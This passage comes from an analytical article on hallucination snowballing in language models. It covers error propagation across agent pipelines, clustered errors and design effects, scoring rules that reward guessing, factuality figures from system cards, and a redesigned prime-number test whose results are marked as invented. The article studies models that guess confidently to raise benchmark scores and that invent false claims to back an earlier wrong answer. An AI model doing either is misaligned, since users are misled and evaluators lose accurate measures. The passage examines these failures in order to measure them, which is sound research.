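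The later experiment also tested where to put the checks. A program compared the numbers with reference data, either once at the end or after each of the first three agents. The single check at the end left 58.4% of the errors in the report, while the checks between agents left 16.2%.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their comparison doesn't quite show this, because the final check could only detect errors, while the earlier ones also passed corrections to the next agent. A final check that sent the report back for revision might have done much better. Still, it is easier to match a figure with its source before another agent has turned it into a percentage or a sentence. The check after the first agent alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and the other two raised the total to only 76.9%.

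The corrections had drawbacks. In about a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong figure without putting in the right one. The reports averaged 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, compared with 4.44 for the reports with only a final check.

### Which results count as snowballing

None of these studies shows a model rejecting a false claim it made to support its own wrong answer, so none shows a snowballed hallucination under the full definition.

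| Study | Source of the first error | Relation of later errors to it | Closest thing to a recognition test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues, altered sentence | Researchers | Mostly unrelated | None |
| Sinha and colleagues, altered history | Researchers | New mistakes of the same kind | Separate tests of looking up and adding numbers |
| Serval, altered count | Researchers | Follow from it correctly | None |
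| Chakrabarti, consecutive claims | The model | Not measured | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | The user's question | Accept it or build on it | Telling the model to look at the image again |
| Zhan and colleagues | The agent | Appear to follow from it | None |
| Singh and Pawar | Researchers | Calculations and text based on it | A different model looking for errors |

The altered count and the financial reports are examples of plain error propagation. An agent that receives only the $71.2 billion figure has no information showing that the figure is wrong. The invented explanation about supply chains is closer to snowballing, because it is a new claim that supports a false one.

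Self-conditioning in the running-total task is harder to classify. The models looked up and added numbers almost perfectly when these were separate tasks, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain their mistakes. But a wrong total at one turn doesn't support a wrong total at another, so the model is repeating a kind of error rather than making false claims to support an earlier answer.

The long answers and the research agents' output could contain actual snowballed hallucinations, since the models made the first errors themselves. To count them, researchers would need to identify the false claims that support an earlier error and test whether the same model recognizes each one as false, using true claims as a control. For a research agent, the test would also need to include the documents it had read.

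## What this means for measuring factual reliability

Most tests of factual reliability mark each answer right or wrong, or count the false claims in it. Snowballing makes both kinds of score harder to interpret.

GPT-4 got 442 of the 500 flight questions wrong when it answered at once and 21 wrong when it reasoned first, so its accuracy on the same questions was 12% or 96% depending on the prompt. The lower figure fairly measures what GPT-4 did with one prompt, but not what it could work out. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* makes this distinction between behaviour and capability, and points out that a model may not display a capability in response to a particular prompt.

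Short, separate questions can also mislead in the other direction, by overstating how reliable a model will be in a longer exchange. GPT-4 correctly said that there was no flight from City K to City G when asked about that alone, but it would still have told a traveller who asked for a route to take that flight. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that about 70% to 90% of errors in conversations came from the model's earlier replies, while the rest arose only in the last turn. The paper's training method relies on the model doing better when it gets the complete question in a single turn, and uses that answer as the standard for its answer at the end of a conversation.

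Benchmarks often require "Yes" or "No" as the first word so that software can score the reply easily. This stops a chat model from reasoning before it answers, so its score partly reflects having to commit early. A reasoning model may lose nothing under the same instruction, because it can reason before its visible reply begins. Comparing their scores would then mix differences in knowledge with differences in when each model had to commit. A useful report would state whether reasoning was on and give scores for both answer-first and reasoning-first replies.

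### Root errors and follow-on claims

Suppose a model writes two biographies of ten claims each. In the first, it wrongly calls a politician a doctor, then adds a medical school, a hospital, a speciality and a prize to match. In the second, it gives the wrong birthplace, election date, spouse's name, book title and cause of death.

| | First biography | Second biography |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claims | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
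| Root errors | 1 | 5 |
| Follow-on claims | 4 | 0 |
| False claims likely to remain if the model gets the first one right | 0 | 4 |

Both biographies score 50%, but looking up the politician's profession would probably fix every error in the first, while the second needs five separate corrections.

Counting only root errors would understate how misleading the first biography is, because its reader still comes away with five false beliefs, and the invented hospital may make the invented profession more convincing. It seems best to report root errors and follow-on claims separately, along with the share of follow-on claims that the model rejects in a recognition test. The total number of claims matters too, because a model could add ten safe facts to either biography and halve its false-claim rate without removing a single error.

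A false claim that comes after an error is not always a follow-on claim, because the error may not have caused it. To check, researchers could correct the suspected root error, have the model write the rest again several times, and see whether the later claim disappears. They would also need to regenerate the text with the error left in for comparison, since a claim can disappear just because the model drew different words.

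Another approach is to count the responses that contain at least one error, which can change how models rank. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from the GPT-5 system card, 12.7% of the reasoning model o3's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's. But 22.0% of o3's responses contained a major error, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's.

The chart also offers weak evidence that errors cluster within responses. With thinking on, GPT-5 made 7.2 correct claims per response, and 4.5% of its claims were incorrect, which implies about 7.5 claims per response. If the errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one, but only 4.8% contained a major one. Either most of the errors were minor or they tended to occur together, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

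### How clustering shrinks a sample

Clustered errors also make a result less certain than the number of claims suggests. Suppose each answer contains *m* claims, and any two claims in the same answer have a correlation of *ρ* in whether they are false. The variance of the measured error rate is then larger than it would be for independent claims by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

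*design effect* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

If 100 answers contain ten claims each and errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.3 (an illustrative figure), the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 1,000 claims then give about as much precision as 270 independent ones. If 20% of the claims are false, the 95% margin of error is about 4.8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 1,000 independent claims.

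This correction is large enough to change a conclusion. If a second model has an error rate of 16% on a sample of the same size, the four-point difference exceeds the naive margin of 3.4 points but is well within the corrected margin of 6.5 points.

Lengthening each answer from 10 claims to 20 raises the effective sample size only from 270 to about 300, whereas doubling the number of answers doubles it.

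The correlation between claims in real answers is uncertain. In the GPT-4o biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, it was about 0.1 between neighbouring statements and close to zero between others. If only neighbours are correlated, the design effect for ten claims is only 1.18. But that analysis deliberately removed differences between well-known and obscure people. Those differences should be included here, because claims that tend to be false together affect the margin of error in the same way whether one led to another or the model knew little about the topic.

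The simplest way to account for errors clustering within answers is to treat each answer, rather than each claim, as the unit, for example by resampling whole answers when calculating the margin of error. Chakrabarti accounts for clustering by fitting a statistical model in which each answer has its own baseline error rate.

### Why self-checks can miss follow-on claims

When a model checks its work in the same session, its first answer is still in the context. The claims it made to support that answer agree with it, so a consistency check will tend to pass them. A new session removes this problem, but the reviewer still has to find the error.

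Some hallucination detectors look for uncertainty in the model's own probabilities. On the 9677 question, such a detector might flag the opening "No", and perhaps the choice of 13, since the model could have named many other factors. But after "13 × 745 =", the model probably gives 9677 a probability close to 1, because the sentence was leading up to that number. The model would then look most confident at the point where the equation becomes false.

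Chakrabarti gives a mathematical account of what these detectors leave out. As before, *p* comes from the writing model, *p*ₛ from a stronger one, and *δ* is their disagreement about a token. Averaged over the tokens the writing model might choose,

average of *δ*² = (*H*(*p*, *p*ₛ) − *H*(*p*))² + Var(*δ*)

*H*(*p*) is the writing model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. *H*(*p*, *p*ₛ) measures how unlikely its choices are under the stronger model, and Var(*δ*) measures how much the two models' disagreement varies from token to token. Only *H*(*p*) can be calculated without the stronger model.

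In the Qwen3 models, entropy and disagreement rose together at the start of a false claim. Entropy then fell halfway back within one token, while disagreement took three to five. This is consistent with semantic entropy being a weaker signal on later errors.

A model's own uncertainty could still be useful despite the equation, because a detector needs only a signal that tends to accompany false claims, not every term in the formula. Drawing several fresh answers could catch the false factorisation, since the model might name a different factor each time. Disagreement with a stronger model is far from proof of an error. When Chakrabarti used this disagreement to mark suspicious tokens, it ranked a token from an unsupported claim above one from a supported claim 68% to 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

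Outside evidence works best when it doesn't depend on either model's judgement. A calculator gives 13 × 745 = 9685 whatever the model has already written, and software can look up a flight in the list. A search can check biographies, but less reliably. The search should start with the claims that others depend on, because confirming that a hospital exists doesn't show that the politician worked there.

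### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, develop their earlier argument that tests encourage models to guess. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to favour models that guess.

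The paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, even though it made more than three times as many errors. If a right answer earns one point, GPT-5-mini scores higher once the test deducts more than about a twelfth of a point for each wrong answer.

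GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy also did not mean that it knew less. When the prompt told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and "I don't know" scores zero, a model with confidence *c* can expect

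*c* − *L*(1 − *c*)

points for answering. This is positive only when *c* is greater than *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). To set a threshold *t*, the tester therefore uses a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). (The 2025 version of the paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3, as the 2026 version has it.)

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 55% confidence | Expected score at 87% confidence |
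| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Any | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.80 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.50 | −0.30 |

In the earlier toy calculation, the model assigned a 55% probability to 9677 not being prime. With a penalty of 3, its best choice would be to answer "I don't know", which would leave no wrong answer for later claims to support. The rule can therefore prevent snowballing by discouraging an early commitment.

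Penalizing wrong answers works less well when a model is confident and wrong. On the flight questions, GPT-4 gave the wrong answer an average probability of about 87%. If that probability reflected its confidence, GPT-4 would still have answered with a penalty of 3.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the scoring rule changes how effective a remedy for hallucination appears. Each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, independently, and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. The table shows the average score without and with the remedy.

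| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

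The remedy appears to hurt all four models under ordinary accuracy scoring, but it helps all of them when the scoring includes a penalty or the rule is stated. However, the small gains in the fourth column come from a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers because abstaining made no sense.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering. The prompt stated the penalty, but this did not stop them from being overconfident.

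Asking the same question twice would also often fail to reveal a wrong answer that the model usually gives. Judging from GPT-4's error rate with random sampling, two independent replies to a flight question would both have reached the wrong verdict at least 76% of the time. A judge might still notice that the two replies gave different routes.

The argument about guessing explains why a model might risk a wrong first answer, but not why it then writes a claim that it would identify as false if asked about it separately. The 2025 version of the paper mentions snowballing only in a list of causes proposed by other researchers. It suggests treating a long response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, while acknowledging that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination. Under this rule, a bare "No" to whether 9677 is prime is scored the same as a "No" with a false factorisation,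 so the rule does not discourage the second error.

As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, a test that states a penalty also differs from most real use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering.

### What benchmarks and system cards score in 2026

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, which scores replies to real users from 1 to 10. But a reply that admits ignorance might score only 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair reply with some hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

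In its system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks, Anthropic reports right, wrong and uncertain answers separately, and subtracts the wrong from the right to get a net score. Each wrong answer therefore loses one point, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

The separate figures matter because different mixtures of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can give similar net scores. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, giving more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that the model was unsure 55.2% of the time and wrong 12.1% of the time on a test of obscure facts in 12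 languages. That leaves about 33% right and a net score of about 21 points when each wrong answer cancels one right answer. If each wrong answer cancelled three, the score would be slightly negative.

The choice of denominator can change a ranking too. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on the AA-Omniscience Index, which weighs correct answers against invented ones, but 15th on the same benchmark's non-hallucination rate, which covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose one model gets 70 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 10, while another gets 40 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 50. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives the first model a higher net score, 50 to the second's 30. But the first gave a wrong answer to two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right, compared with one-sixth for the second.

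These tests mostly use short answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests longer replies, using ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at the fastest settings with the least reasoning. This is encouraging because models should be most likely to commit to an answer early at those settings.

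The comparison may favour Astra somewhat, because a test built from older models' known mistakes is harder for those models than for a new one that makes different mistakes. Neither measure gives credit for abstaining itself, and neither shows whether one error led to others, since both count a response once whether it contains one false claim or five.

*HalluHard* (2026) covers whole conversations that start from 950 questions in law, research, medicine and coding. It tells models to cite support for their factual claims, so a checker can examine the citations. Hallucination rates varied with the turn, the model's capacity, the amount of reasoning and the type of data. A rate for each turn is useful, but it doesn't show which errors in the third turn depended on an error in the first.

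None of these scores separates root errors from follow-on claims, but two research papers come closer. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) splits the output of a chain of agents into single claims and follows them from one agent to the next, because a score for the final response can't show where an error began. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* similarly divides failures into inherited and local ones, but it does so for whole replies rather than single claims.

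Chakrabarti counted 2,858 false claims that began a run and 10,900 that directly followed another false claim. These categories are based only on position, so a model that knows nothing about a topic could produce one "first" error and nine "later" ones even if none depended on another. A proper count would also require testing whether later errors depend on earlier ones and whether the model can recognize its errors.

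### A redesigned prime-number test

Researchers could turn the original prime questions into a better test of snowballing. They could start with 500 primes and 500 composite numbers from the same range, each the product of two primes above 30, so that a model couldn't score well by always giving the same answer or by checking only the last digit. They would ask about each number twice, in separate sessions. In one, the model would have to begin with "Yes" or "No" and then explain, with any hidden reasoning turned off. In the other, it would have to reason before answering.

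The second prompt should ask for the remainder from each division. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* notes that a list of remainders would be clear evidence of reasoning, while going through the possible factors and merely asserting that each one fails is ambiguous. The researchers should also record both the first and final answers, so that the results show any correction.

Here is how invented results might look:

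| Condition | Primes right | Products right | All numbers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer first | 20% | 94% | 57% |
| Reason first | 96% | 94% | 95% |

When a test contains only primes, reasoning seems to raise accuracy by 76 percentage points. On a balanced set of primes and composite numbers, the gain is 38 points, because the model usually answered "No" without reasoning and so already got most of the composite numbers right.

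The products also show whether the model invents reasons for right answers. It might correctly say that 9797 is not prime but give the wrong factors instead of 97 and 101.

In the answer-first condition, the model gets 400 primes wrong. Suppose it names one false factor each time. The researchers would ask about each false factor in a new session and mix in an equal number of questions about true factors, matched to the false ones as closely as possible. If the model claimed that 13 divides 9677, for example, the matching question could be whether 13 divides 9763, which is 13 × 751.

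Now compare two models that both reject 90% of their own false factors:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False factors rejected | 360 of 400 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| True factors rejected (false-alarm rate) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Share of all rejections that are correct | 60% | 95% |
| Recognition rate minus false-alarm rate | 30 points | 85 points |

Model A's "No" is weak evidence that a factor is false. Half the factors in the test are false, and among the factors Model A rejects, the share is only 60%. Among those Model B rejects, it is 95%.

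The last row, the recognition rate minus the false-alarm rate, estimates the share of factors a model can judge correctly. This assumes that the model judges a share *k* of the factors correctly and, on the rest, answers "No" with some fixed probability *g*, whether the factor is true or false. Its recognition rate is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*g* and its false-alarm rate is (1 − *k*)*g*, so the difference is *k*. By this estimate, Model A can judge about 30% of the factors and Model B about 85%. Real models won't divide so neatly into judging and guessing, but the corrected figures are far better than the uncorrected 90%.

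Each model produced 360 apparent snowballed hallucinations on 500 primes, a rate of 72%. The correction would also lower this overall rate, to about 24% for Model A and 68% for Model B, by counting only the primes where the model both made a false claim and could judge it.

In the reason-first condition, the model would give wrong answers for only 20 primes. If it rejected the false factors in 18 of these answers, its recognition rate would again be 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. The overall snowball rate would fall from 72% to 3.6%, before any correction for false alarms.
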